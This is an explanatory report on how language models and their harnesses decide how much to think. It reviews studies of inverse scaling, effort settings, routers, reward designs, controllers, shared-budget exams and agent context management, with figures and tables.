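*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Aryo Gema and colleagues, July 2025) showed that models can lose accuracy by thinking longer. In one task, the model has to count its fruits when it has an apple and an orange, but the question also includes an irrelevant probability that the apple is of a certain variety. As their reasoning grew longer, Claude models paid more attention to this detail and made more mistakes. OpenAI's reasoning models were less distracted, but tended to treat questions that resembled a famous problem as that problem. In a task about predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led some models to shift from the sensible assumption that study time matters most to weaker clues.

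Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out the effect, so the results don't show how common it is. They do show that thinking can make a model's answer worse, which makes it harmful even when tokens are free. To manage its thinking well, a model would need to notice when its reasoning had begun to lead it away from a good answer.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much better-known study from 2025, researchers at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

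On the easiest puzzles, models that did not reason first did about as well as reasoning models, or better. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain level of difficulty all the models failed completely. The reasoning models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles got harder, then fewer as they approached that level, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. The Apple researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on how the models scale their reasoning.

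Alex Lawsen soon objected to the design in a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that the test required models to write out every move. Fifteen discs need 32,767 moves, which take more tokens than the models were allowed, and some models wrote that they were stopping to save space. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles were impossible because the boat was too small for the number of people, but the test still counted models as failing them. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models handled the 15-disc puzzle well.

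These objections weaken the claim that the models could not reason about large puzzles. They matter even more for the falling effort, because it makes sense for a model to stop reasoning about 32,767 moves if they can't fit in its answer. The drop in effort would be evidence of bad management if the models stopped early on puzzles they could have solved with more thought, but the study did not separate those from puzzles they could not have solved.

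The models in all these studies are now old. In the 2026 planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro used its whole allowance of tokens on some tasks, so not all models reduce their effort on hard puzzles. This isn't clearly better management, though, because a model that runs out of tokens didn't stop in time to give an answer.

### Who decides in the products?

AI laboratories use three ways of setting how long a model thinks, often together. In the simplest, a person sets the level of effort. Developers can set OpenAI's reasoning models to low, medium or high effort, and later versions added more levels. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, let developers choose a token budget, which limits how many tokens the model may use for thinking. With these settings, the developer mostly decides how much thinking a problem gets, although the model may finish early.

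In the second arrangement, a router chooses a model or a mode before the answer begins. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that picks between them. The router's choice depends on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether the task needs tools, and requests such as "think hard about this". It has to estimate the difficulty from the question, which can be misleading. For example, "When does my lease end?" looks easy, but it is harder to answer if the lease has three amendments.

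In the third arrangement, the model decides how long to think as it works. Anthropic introduced a version of this, called adaptive thinking, with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The developer still sets a general level of effort, but the model decides whether each request needs extended thinking and how much.

When OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, in September 2025, it compared the two models on requests from its own employees. Among the tenth of requests that used the fewest tokens, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. Among the tenth that used the most, it spent about twice as long reasoning, editing and testing. GPT-5-Codex therefore varied its effort more than GPT-5 did. But OpenAI sorted the requests by tokens used, not by difficulty, so a model that put the most effort into the wrong requests could produce the same figures. Testing the model's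 judgement would require giving it more or less time than it chose on the same requests and measuring how the results changed.

### Training a model to pay for its thoughts

C. Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues put the value of computation directly into the reward in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, published in October 2024. Their reward for a trace is

log P(answer | question, trace) − log P(answer | question) − cost of the trace,

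where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and the cost rises with the number of tokens. Suppose that the cost of a trace is 0.1. If it raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39, and the reward is 1.29. If the model was already 95% sure and the trace raises this to 97%, the gain is about 0.02 and the reward is −0.08. The model wrote several traces for each question, the researchers trained it on the ones with the highest rewards, and they repeated the process. Compared with two standard ways of getting models to reason, this reduced the number of tokens by 20–37% across three models, with about the same accuracy.

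The reward is calculated from a finished trace and the known correct answer, but when the model is in use, it has to predict whether thinking will help before doing it. Training on many questions is meant to teach the model to make that prediction. The designers still have to set the penalty for each token, and the method needs questions with known answers.

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, gave the model a simpler choice. The first token of its response has to be a label for one of three modes: hardly any thinking, short thinking or long thinking. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to reason from R1's traces, on competition mathematics. In the first part of the training, a right answer after L further tokens earned

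- 1.3 × 0.99984ᴸ in the quickest mode,
- 1.2 × 0.99994ᴸ in the short mode,
- 1 in the long mode.

With these numbers, the quickest mode is the best choice for answers of up to about 800 tokens, the short mode for answers of up to about 3,000, and the long mode for anything longer. During training, answers counted as wrong if they exceeded 1,024 tokens in the quickest mode or 3,000 in the short mode.

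The researchers needed several more measures to keep the model from settling on one mode. If one mode does slightly better early on, the model uses it more, learns more about it, and soon stops trying the others. They made the model try every mode for the first 45 of the 90 training steps, and adjusted the training signal to push each mode towards a third of the attempts.

The model did learn to sort problems by difficulty. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty, it mostly used the quickest mode on the easiest level and long thinking on the hardest, although it never saw the levels during training. Early in training, when the researchers were assigning the modes, its long answers were right more often than its quick ones. By the end, its quick answers were right more often, because the model was using long thinking for the harder problems.

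The table compares the trained model with the original on MATH-500 and on two sets not used in training. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and the AIME figures combine the 2024 and 2025 competitions.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 83.1% | 78.1% | 1,930 | 459 |
| MATH-500 | 79.6% | 78.2% | 4,743 | 2,810 |
| AIME | 24.8% | 24.9% | 12,266 | 10,716 |

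The token savings are largest on the easiest problems, as they should be. But accuracy on GSM8K fell by five percentage points, so the model was cutting some reasoning it needed. It lost about one correct answer for every 29,000 tokens saved on GSM8K, compared with one for every 138,000 on MATH-500. Whether either trade-off is worthwhile depends on the value of a correct answer, and the model had no information about that.

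The reward can encourage a model to sacrifice accuracy for speed. For example, if the quickest mode has an 80% chance of solving a problem in 256 tokens, for a reward of 1.25, and long thinking has a 95% chance, for a reward of 1, the expected rewards are 1.00 and 0.95. A model that maximises its reward will then choose the quickest mode and be wrong more often. In the last 30 training steps, the researchers gave all right answers the same reward, but by then the model had learned most of its habits.

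An earlier attempt by Kassenaar and colleagues failed. They offered a model only short and long modes for playing Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model settled on a single mode within 30 to 50 steps, whatever reward they tried. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and using more tokens did not make failed attempts succeed. A model can learn when to think longer only from problems where extra thought sometimes changes the result, and in this experiment the longer mode helped on practically no problems.

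The system's designers chose the three modes, with their limits and rewards, and tested the system on one small model. The model has to choose a mode before it starts thinking, and it can't change that choice if a problem that looked easy turns out to be hard halfway through.

### A separate controller

Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, put the decision inside the trace. A controller with four billion parameters reads another model's reasoning as it develops, and at the ends of paragraphs it chooses one of four actions:

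- let the reasoning continue;
- tell the reasoner to be more concise;
- tell it to skip to the solution, with only the steps it needs;
- tell it to stop and give its answer.

The last three work by adding a short instruction to the trace. Only the controller learns, while the reasoner stays as it was. For each training problem, the system makes several attempts. A wrong one earns −1, and a right one of length L earns

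1 + 0.5 × (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min),

where L_max and L_min are the lengths of the longest and shortest right attempts. If the right attempts took 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, they earn 1.5, 1.25 and 1. A quick wrong answer earns no more than a slow one, so the controller can't profit by giving up early.

On four tests of mathematics and science, the controller raised the average accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter reasoner from 53.3% to 59.0% and reduced its tokens by 47.3%. It also worked with reasoners that were not used in its training. The average accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B rose from 71.0% to 74.1% with 53.7% fewer tokens. With a 32-billion-parameter reasoner, accuracy stayed about the same and tokens fell by 45.6%. The token counts exclude the controller's own computation, but Wen and colleagues report that the whole system was still faster in a comparison with equal GPU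 memory.

Part of the gain in accuracy may come from a test set-up that lowered the reasoner's scores when it worked without the controller. Alone, the seven-billion-parameter reasoner scored 85.2% on MATH-500 and 32.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but DeepSeek had reported 92.8% and 49.1% for the same model. Even with the controller, it reached only 88.0% and 42.4%. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise there from 50.0% to 56.7% amounts to two more correct answers. The reduction in tokens is more reliable because it is large and consistent.

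Wen and colleagues also used several general-purpose models from 2026 as the controller, without training them for the job. The table shows how well the seven-billion-parameter reasoner performed with each one.

| Controller | MATH-500 accuracy | Change in tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | Change in tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 85.2% | | 50.0% | |
| MetaCtrl | 88.0% | −42.5% | 56.7% | −44.2% |
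| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.6% | −37.7% | 36.0% | −43.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.0% | −48.5% | 36.7% | −47.7% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 78.2% | −43.8% | 30.0% | −26.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.4% | −53.6% | 30.0% | −59.1% |

All four general-purpose models in the table reduced accuracy on both tests, and three of them often cut the reasoning short on difficult problems. A fifth model, Qwen-3.8-Flash, more than doubled the length of the reasoning on MATH-500 but lowered accuracy to 71.4%. On GPQA Diamond, all five except Qwen-3.8-Flash raised accuracy. These results are some evidence that capable models of 2026 do not automatically judge well how much thought a problem needs. They are weaker evidence about how the models manage their own thinking, because the models were supervising a much weaker reasoner with seven billion parameters, which may still have far to go on a problem that looks nearly finished to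 GPT-5.6-Luna.

Surprisingly, training mostly taught the controller when to let the reasoner continue. Before training, on the hardest MATH-500 problems, the controller instructed the reasoner to be concise at 86.9% of its decisions and let it continue at only 0.6%. After training, it let the reasoner continue at 77.2% of its decisions on those problems and 65.8% on the easiest. It instructed the reasoner to stop at 5.0% of its decisions on the hardest problems and 15.0% on the easiest.

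How much risk the controller takes still depends on the bonus for brevity, which its designers chose. Suppose the reasoner is certain to be right, and so earn 1, if it uses as many tokens as the longest correct attempt. With a bonus of 0.5, stopping it at the shortest length earns 1.5 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The two choices have the same expected reward when the chance of being right is 80%, so stopping early is worth up to a 20% risk of error. Raising the bonus to 1 raises the acceptable risk to 33%. When Wen and colleagues made that change, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 82.0% on MATH-500 and from 56.7% to 30.7% on the AIME. A user who wants a quick guess about removal costs and a user who is checking a contract need different bonuses, but the controller can't distinguish between them.

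The controller also can't choose which idea the reasoner pursues. It can stop a trace that keeps checking a correct sum, but if the reasoner has dropped a promising approach, as in the wrong answers that Wang and colleagues studied, none of the four actions will return it to that approach.

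## Can models divide a fixed budget of thinking among several problems?

When a test gives a model a single problem, the test's designers have to decide how heavily to penalize thinking. They don't need to set a penalty when several problems share a fixed budget, because each token used on one problem is a token that could have earned points on another. A shared budget therefore tests the management of mental activity more directly, since the model has to choose what to think about as well as for how long.

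Suppose a model has 10,000 tokens for an exam with three questions.

| Question | Points | Tokens needed | Points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 8,000 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 10 | 4,000 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 5,000 | 1.6 |

If the model works in order, it uses 8,000 tokens on question 1, has too few left for either of the others, and scores 3 points out of 21. If it starts with the question that offers the most points per token, it answers questions 2 and 3 with 9,000 tokens and scores 18, the most it can get. Question 1 would be worth solving if it were the only one, but here the model has to give up the other 18 points to solve it.

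Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after the task of packing the most valuable load into a bag of limited capacity. Choosing the questions with the most points per token is a good rule, but it can fail. If a model with 10,000 tokens first spends 2,000 on a 6-point question, it has too few left for a 20-point question that takes 9,000. Given the token counts, an ordinary program could find the best choice for a 20-question exam almost instantly. But an exam lists only the points, so the model has to guess how many tokens each question will take and whether its answer will be right, and it should revise those guesses as it works.

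If more tokens gradually improve the chance of a right answer, each new batch should go wherever it raises the expected score most. Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026), in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a separate program to divide a fixed budget according to each problem's predicted difficulty. With a tight budget, the program strongly favoured easy problems, and as the budget grew, it shifted tokens to medium problems and then to hard ones. It helped most with moderate budgets, where there was a real choice about how to divide the tokens.

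### An exam with one budget

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models can divide a fixed budget of thinking among several problems on their own. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 and three Qwen3 models) and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. They used 50 exams each of 5, 10 and 20 questions, drawn from a collection of olympiad mathematics problems that excluded the hardest ones.

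Each model received all the questions, their point values and the total token budget, and then wrote one reasoning trace for the whole exam. It could take the questions in any order, abandon one or come back to it later. After the trace ended, the researchers asked for the final answers separately and did not count them against the token budget.

To work out which question a model was thinking about, the researchers divided the trace at the question labels and assigned the text after each label to that question. They treated a question as attempted if it received at least 200 tokens or came up in two separate places. They then correlated the models' effort and order of work with the position, difficulty and point value of the questions. The table gives the average correlations for the seven models, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation and −1 is a perfect reversal.

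| Correlation | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Order of work with order on the paper | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Order of work with point value | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Effort with position on the paper | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort with difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort with point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order, using less and less of their thinking budget on later ones. The number of points a question was worth made almost no difference. This policy earned 3 out of 21 points in the example above.

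Fan and colleagues also read the falling correlation with difficulty as a sign of poor control. They think a model keeps working on a hard question once it has started, if the budget allows, but does not decide in advance to give the question more tokens. That may be right, but the figures don't establish it. When 20 questions compete for the same tokens, a model that allocated them well would skip many of the hard ones, which would also lower the correlation.

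The models attempted a smaller share of the questions as the exams got longer. The five smaller models attempted an average of 4.0 questions out of 5, but only 8.1 out of 20. DeepSeek-V4 Flash attempted 4.5 out of 10 and 4.7 out of 20, and used no tokens on 69% of the questions in the longest exams.

### Did they choose the right questions?

Skipping questions is sensible if the model skips the right ones. To check this, the researchers had each model solve every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. They valued each question at its points divided by the tokens the model used, or at zero if the model got it wrong. If a model attempted six questions in an exam, they compared those six with the six that had the highest value.

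In exams of ten questions with randomly assigned points, the two sets overlapped by 0.59 on average, the same as choosing questions at random would have given. The overlap with the questions that came first on the exam was 0.76.

On average, 32% of the reasoning tokens went to questions that the model had failed even with the large budget. A model often can't tell that it will fail until it has tried, so this figure partly reflects hindsight. The share ranged from 51% for the weakest model to 18% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro, but stronger models also had fewer such questions to spend tokens on. The chance-level overlap is better evidence of bad management, because the points were printed beside the questions and a model should have beaten chance just by preferring the questions worth more.

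### Plans, reordered papers and equal shares

Fan and colleagues added an instruction telling models that the questions differed in difficulty and that they should plan their token use wisely. In the 20-question exams, this raised the share of questions that the five smaller models attempted from 0.40 to 0.54. But the models still followed the exam's order nearly as closely (0.60, compared with 0.64), and the correlation between their effort and the point values fell from 0.16 to 0.08. They spread their tokens more evenly but did not shift them toward the questions worth more points. Telling the models that they could skip questions had a similar but smaller effect, and suggesting that they recheck their answers did not help.

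The researchers also changed the order of the questions on the papers. In one version, the easy questions were worth the most and came first, so working straight down the page was close to ideal. In another, the questions and their points were the same, but the hardest and least valuable came first. The two DeepSeek-V4 models, the strongest in the study, still worked roughly from the top, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 percentage points on average.

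The smaller models mostly lost nothing, and some of them adapted. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between the order in which it worked and the order in which the questions were listed was 0.73 when the easy, valuable questions came first and −0.25 when they came last, so in the second case it tended to work backwards. Even when all questions carried equal points, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.26. A model that considered only position would not change like this, so there is some ability, not visible in the averages, to notice that the first questions are less worth attempting. However, this ability did not make Qwen3-32B's overall choice of questions better than chance.

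A third comparison was with dividing the budget equally and solving each question separately, which needs no judgement. With 5 questions, the models' own allocation beat the equal split by 2.6 percentage points. With 10 questions there was little difference, and with 20 the equal split won by 5.0 points and did better for every model. Bad allocation may not account for the whole gap, because solving questions separately also spares a model the distraction of the other 19.

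The pattern was even clearer in a test where four of the models had to predict what short Python functions would return. The budget covered about three typical questions. The models followed the order of the questions almost exactly (0.99), and their effort had almost no relation to the points (0.02). If each question is worth a random 1 to 15 points, the first three are worth 24 points on average, while the three most valuable of 20 are worth about 42. A model that ignores the points can therefore lose over 40% of the score it could have earned, if the questions take about the same number of tokens.

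These results have three limitations. Dividing a trace by question labels is approximate, because a model may mention question 2 while still thinking about question 5. The prompt also ended with an instruction to think through each question carefully, which may have encouraged the model to take them one at a time. Finally, the models saw the budget only once, then reasoned in one uninterrupted trace with no updates on how much of it was left.

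The bigger gap is the lack of any leading closed model. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) did test GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on limited budgets, with a running count of how much each system had used and had left. But each problem had its own allowance of up to 100 model calls (1,200 for large programming tasks), so saving on one problem did not help with another. Nobody seems to have published a shared-budget exam for leading closed models.

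### Committing to a plan before starting

A model might fail these exams because it judges the questions badly, or because it judges them well but then works too long on the first one. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) separated these causes by scoring the plan a model makes before it starts any work. The study tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and a set of very hard questions from many subjects.

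Each model first solved every problem on its own, while the researchers recorded whether it was right and how many tokens it used. The same model then saw a group of about 30 problems and a budget equal to half the tokens it had used on them. It had to list the problems it would attempt, in order, with a number of tokens for each. A program compared the plan with the records and gave it a score of

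efficiency = (points from the plan − points from a random order) / (best possible points − points from a random order).

If a random order would earn 6 points and a planner with perfect knowledge would earn 12, a plan that earns 9 scores 0.5 and a plan that earns 3 scores −0.5.

The program scored every plan in two ways. In the first, the plan's token allowances were only advisory, and each problem used as many tokens as the model had originally needed, until the budget ran out. In the second, the allowances were binding, so a problem earned its point only if its allowance was large enough, and the program deducted the whole allowance even if it was too small. The average efficiency was 0.10 with advisory allowances and −0.60 with binding ones.

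The first figure fits the results of Fan and colleagues, since the models chose and ordered problems only slightly better than chance. The second shows that they were also bad at predicting how much reasoning each problem would need. They set aside too little for 80% of the problems they chose, typically about a quarter of what was needed. Even when the budget was large enough to cover every problem in full, plans with binding allocations missed 82% of the available points. This also happened when Al Nazi and Roy Dipta used only problems the model had already solved, so overconfidence about impossible questions was not the only cause.

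A score of −0.60 makes the models look worse than they are, because the random order used for comparison did not have to set allowances. A fairer comparison keeps each model's chosen problems and their order but divides the budget equally among them. In the plans where the researchers tried this, efficiency rose from −0.57 to −0.13, so equal shares again worked better than the models' own allowances.

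A model that used 4,000 tokens on a problem without a limit might manage with 1,000 if told to. Fan and colleagues tested this by giving three models the token allowances from their own plans. Accuracy rose somewhat for all three, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed within its allowance on only 37% of the problems, GLM 5.1 on 16% and Kimi K2.5 on 6%. The models' original estimates were therefore unrealistic even as targets. The recorded results are also a little unstable. Three repeated attempts at a problem were all right or all wrong in only 83% of cases, so some of the questions that the researchers counted as impossible after one attempt were probably within the model's reach.

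GLM 5.1 is a striking exception to these averages. On programming problems, with extended reasoning, it scored 0.93 when its token numbers were advisory, close to the score of a planner with perfect knowledge, but the same plans scored −0.29 when the numbers were binding. Without extended reasoning, it scored between 0.68 and 0.88 in all four subjects with advisory numbers. So at least one model from 2026 can choose fairly well which problems to do first, but estimates poorly how many tokens they will take.

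Extended reasoning improved accuracy more reliably than it improved planning. But it did help models recognise questions that couldn't be answered from the information given. In the ten models tested both with and without it, extended reasoning raised the share of these questions left out of plans from 26% to 47%.

In a small trial on competition mathematics, three models revised their plans after every problem, which could correct bad estimates. Two models earned more points this way and one earned fewer. However, replanning used three times as many tokens, on average, as solving the problems, and the trial did not count these tokens against the budget. If it had, all three models would have struggled to stay within it.

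The closed models in the study were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, so the study doesn't fill the gap left by the exam experiment.

### Training a model to skip

Models like DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason from one question at a time, each with its own token limit. That training does not reward a model for giving up on one question to answer another. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried training a model to make that trade. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and gave it tests of three mathematics problems: a school-level word problem, a competition problem of medium difficulty and a much harder one from the AIME. The model had to answer in the order given and could not go back, but it could skip problems.

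The training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to write a label before each solution, predicting whether the solution would take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512. A fourth label meant that the problem was not worth attempting. The researchers made the training examples from the model's own work. They labelled correct solutions by their actual length, and marked a problem to be skipped if the model had failed all of several attempts at it.

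In the second stage, the model trained by reinforcement learning on whole tests, with a total of 1,024 tokens for all three problems. It earned one point for each correct answer whose length matched the predicted label. The researchers used Dr. GRPO because GRPO's length bias would have distorted the budgeting they wanted to teach.

The table shows the average number of right answers out of three, before and after training.

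| Order of problems | Token budget | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easiest first | 512 | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Hard problems early | 512 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Easiest first | 1,024 | 0.72 | 1.15 |
| Hard problems early | 1,024 | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| Hard problems early | 4,096 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The most telling change after training is that the order of problems matters much less. With 512 tokens, putting hard problems early lowered the untrained model's score by nearly three quarters, but the trained model's by only a seventh. Training raised accuracy on the last problem in those papers from 2% to 43%. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters and was given only written instructions about the budget, averaged 0.49 on the same papers, about half the trained model's average.

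Not all of this improvement comes from better allocation. With 4,096 tokens the budget hardly matters, since the untrained model did no better than with 2,048, yet training still added about half a point. That gain must come from something else, such as better mathematics or more reliable formatting. When the budget is tight, writing shorter solutions also helps. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) imposed token limits on six newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, and found that the ones with more concise reasoning tended to lose less accuracy. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the trained model skips a hard geometry problem and solves the other two. In another, it attempts all three and succeeds because its first two solutions are shorter.

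The cost labels may not be essential either. A model trained without them, and rewarded only for right answers, did slightly better at the training budget (1.19, compared with 1.12, with hard problems early) but worse when the budget shrank to 512 tokens (0.68, compared with 0.93). Ordinary reinforcement learning on whole papers can therefore teach much of the skill, though explicit predictions seem to help the model adapt to a budget it was not trained on. The trained model also kept its advantage on papers with four or five problems.

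A very small text predictor learned to ration its thinking, to a useful degree, once its reward depended on several problems at once. I think this is good evidence that text predictors can, in principle, learn this skill. It also makes it plausible that the models in the exam experiment failed because they lacked suitable training, though nobody has shown this by training those models and giving them the same exams.

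The small model learned a much narrower skill than the exams require. Every problem was worth the same in training, so the model did not have to weigh points against effort. It could not choose the order of the problems or return to one. The three kinds of problem come from collections that look quite different, so it may have learned to recognise the style of an AIME question rather than to judge difficulty. Zhao and colleagues also note that their problems do not depend on one another. In a house move, though, the answer to one question, such as when the old lease ends, can change how much the others are worth.

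## In a task that runs for hours, who manages the thinking?

In a long task, nearly every result can change what is worth thinking about next. Suppose someone asks an agent to arrange a house move by collecting quotes, booking a firm and having everything ready by the 30th. The agent has a web browser, an email account and a context window that will fill up well before moving day.

The user sets the goal and the deadline, and perhaps how much effort the model puts into each step. The model writes the plan, often because the harness prompts it to make a to-do list first. It then chooses an action, such as emailing three removal firms, using the tools engineers gave it. The harness carries out the action and puts the result into the context window, so it can also affect what the model thinks about. If a firm replies with thirty pages of terms and the harness passes on only the first five, the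 model can't consider a clause about pianos on page twelve.

After a few hundred messages, the context window is nearly full. The harness detects this by counting tokens. It typically has the model summarise the run so far, then replaces the old messages with the summary. An engineer therefore decided when to summarise, and the model decides what to keep. If the removal firm then cancels, the model has to revise its plan, and it has to collect the other quotes again unless the summary included them. The run ends when the model reports that it has finished, when the run reaches a limit set in the harness, or when she stops it.

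### Tree search, summaries, memory and sub-agents

Kokotajlo suggested in 2020 that developers could put tree search around a text predictor. Yao and colleagues did something close to this in 2023 with a method called Tree of Thoughts. A program prompts a language model to propose several next steps and rate them, then keeps the most promising and repeats. Martin had objected that tree search needs a small, fixed set of moves, but here the model writes the moves itself. Engineers still decide how the search branches, and *Thinking Before Thinking* criticises such methods for fixing this before it is clear what kind of work the problem needs.

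While developing R1, DeepSeek tried a search like AlphaGo's and reported that it did not help train the model. Text has far more possible continuations at each step than a board game has moves, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a network to judge unfinished reasoning.

Search can also take a great deal of computation. In *PORA*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their agent with Forest-of-Thought, a newer search method, on 40 simulated customer-service conversations. Both completed 72.5% of them, but Forest-of-Thought processed 98.4 million tokens, while their agent processed 3.3 million.

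Most long-running agents depend on managing what is in the context window. Summaries free up space but lose details. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten. Memory files avoid this by keeping old material outside the window. *PRO-LONG* (2026), for example, describes a harness that keeps a complete log of a run, which the model searches by writing short programs. The model can still miss a detail if it doesn't recognise that there is something worth looking up.

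A sub-agent is a separate copy of a model that does part of the job in its own context window. It returns only its result, so its intermediate work doesn't fill up the main agent's window. A Recursive Language Model stores the whole problem as a variable in a programming environment and writes code that calls a model on parts of it. A call can also start another copy that makes its own calls. On three reasoning tests in *Thinking Before Thinking*, this design scored lower than a simpler agent in all nine comparisons, although the researchers had modified it to fit their experiment.

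| Mechanism | Usually written by engineers | Usually left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | How many branches to grow and keep | The possible steps and their ratings |
| Summaries | When to summarise | What to keep |
| Memory files | The tools for storing and searching | What to note and what to look up |
| Sub-agents | How many can run, and with what tools | What to delegate and what to tell them |
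| Self-calls | The programming environment and limits | How to divide the problem |

The decisions in the right-hand column are learned, in the sense that no engineer wrote a rule for them. Developers may have trained the model specifically to summarise or delegate, or it may be applying more general skills.

### Giving control its own process

An ordinary agent decides what to do next in the same stream of text as the work itself. *Thinking Before Thinking*, published by researchers at Meta in September 2026, tested whether it helps to separate the two. In their design, workers do the task and a controller decides what work is worth doing. The workers are single calls to a model or, for programming tasks, coding agents. The controller repeats a cycle of four stages:

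1. **Assess.** It updates a short account of what the run has established.
2. **Propose.** It lists possible next jobs. It does not see the remaining budget at this stage, so it can list expensive jobs that may be worth the cost.
3. **Evaluate.** It weighs the jobs against the remaining budget and picks one.
4. **Dispatch.** It writes instructions for one or more workers and chooses which earlier results they will see, or it stops and submits an answer.

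The third stage is a rough judgement of the value of computation, made in words without a formula. The controller and the workers share one budget for their calls, so time spent on control leaves less for the task.

The main comparison was with a Direct Control Agent, which had the same models, workers and budget but chose each action in a single call that included the full history. The researchers did not train either controller for the experiment. The table shows percentage scores, first under direct control and then with the separate controller. Both could use up to 100 model calls per problem, or 1,200 on ProgramBench.

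| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 olympiad proofs | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| 120 visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| 507 long reasoning problems (LongCoT-mini) | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| 200 programs to reconstruct (ProgramBench) | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

All twelve differences favour the separate controller, which is unlikely to be luck, but several are small. The 2.5-point gain for Opus 4.8 on the visual puzzles amounts to three puzzles. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, the new system beat OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, which scored 58.0%. But direct control had already reached 63.7%, so over a third of that lead came from other parts of the researchers' design.

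The two systems had equal call allowances but did not use the same number of calls. On ProgramBench, direct control with GPT-5.5 stopped after using about 18% of its allowance, while the separate controller used roughly 89% to 101%, depending on the model. Usage could exceed 100% because workers could finish their jobs after the limit. Results with Opus 4.8 give some evidence that the extra calls don't fully explain the difference in scores. With that model, when direct control's allowance rose from 400 to 1,200 calls, the number it used roughly doubled, from 376 to 768, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%.

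On a budget of 400 calls, the separate controller did worse with Opus 4.8, scoring 56.6% against 62.7%. Four stages of deliberation are apparently a poor use of a small budget, which is consistent with the old objection to thinking about thinking.

The researchers also separated finding a right answer from choosing it:

P(right submission) = P(a right answer appears) × P(submitting it, if one appears).

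If a right answer appears in 80% of runs and the agent submits it in 75% of those, it succeeds 60% of the time. Better control could improve either factor. With Gemini on the proofs, the share of runs that produced a correct proof was 20 percentage points higher with the separate controller. The controller also judged proofs better than the workers did. Given one correct and one incorrect proof, its verdicts ranked the correct one higher 88% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 55% for the workers' own confidence (chance would give 50%). The final choice did not improve with every model. On the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, the separate controller did worse than direct control, apparently because further checking led it to abandon right answers.

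The experiment can't show which part of the design helped, because the researchers changed several parts at once. The separate controller made decisions in stages, worked from a short account instead of the full history, and had different access to memory. Some of its judgement also came from the researchers' instructions. On the reasoning tests, for example, they told the model to continue by default and to recommend stopping only if it would stake the run on an answer, leaving it to judge when an answer met that standard.

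### Learning when a longer thought pays off

Yan and colleagues trained a controller for a narrower decision, whether an agent should think briefly or at length before its next action. In several of their tests, the agent had 8,192 reasoning tokens for up to twenty steps, and each step was allowed either 128 or 1,024. If every step uses its full allowance, a twenty-step run can include at most six long steps. The problem resembles the shared-budget exams, except that the agent doesn't know the later questions in advance.

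To find out when long thinking helps, the researchers saved the exact state of a task partway through and finished it twice from there, once with a short thinking allowance at that step and once with a long one. Both runs otherwise followed the same policy. This method measures effects that appear much later. For example, a long thought about two conflicting calendar entries may look wasteful at the time but prevent a wrong entry and the repairs that would follow.

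The controller learned to predict these differences from what the agent had seen so far. At each step it calculates

U = Q + λG − p₁O − p₂H,

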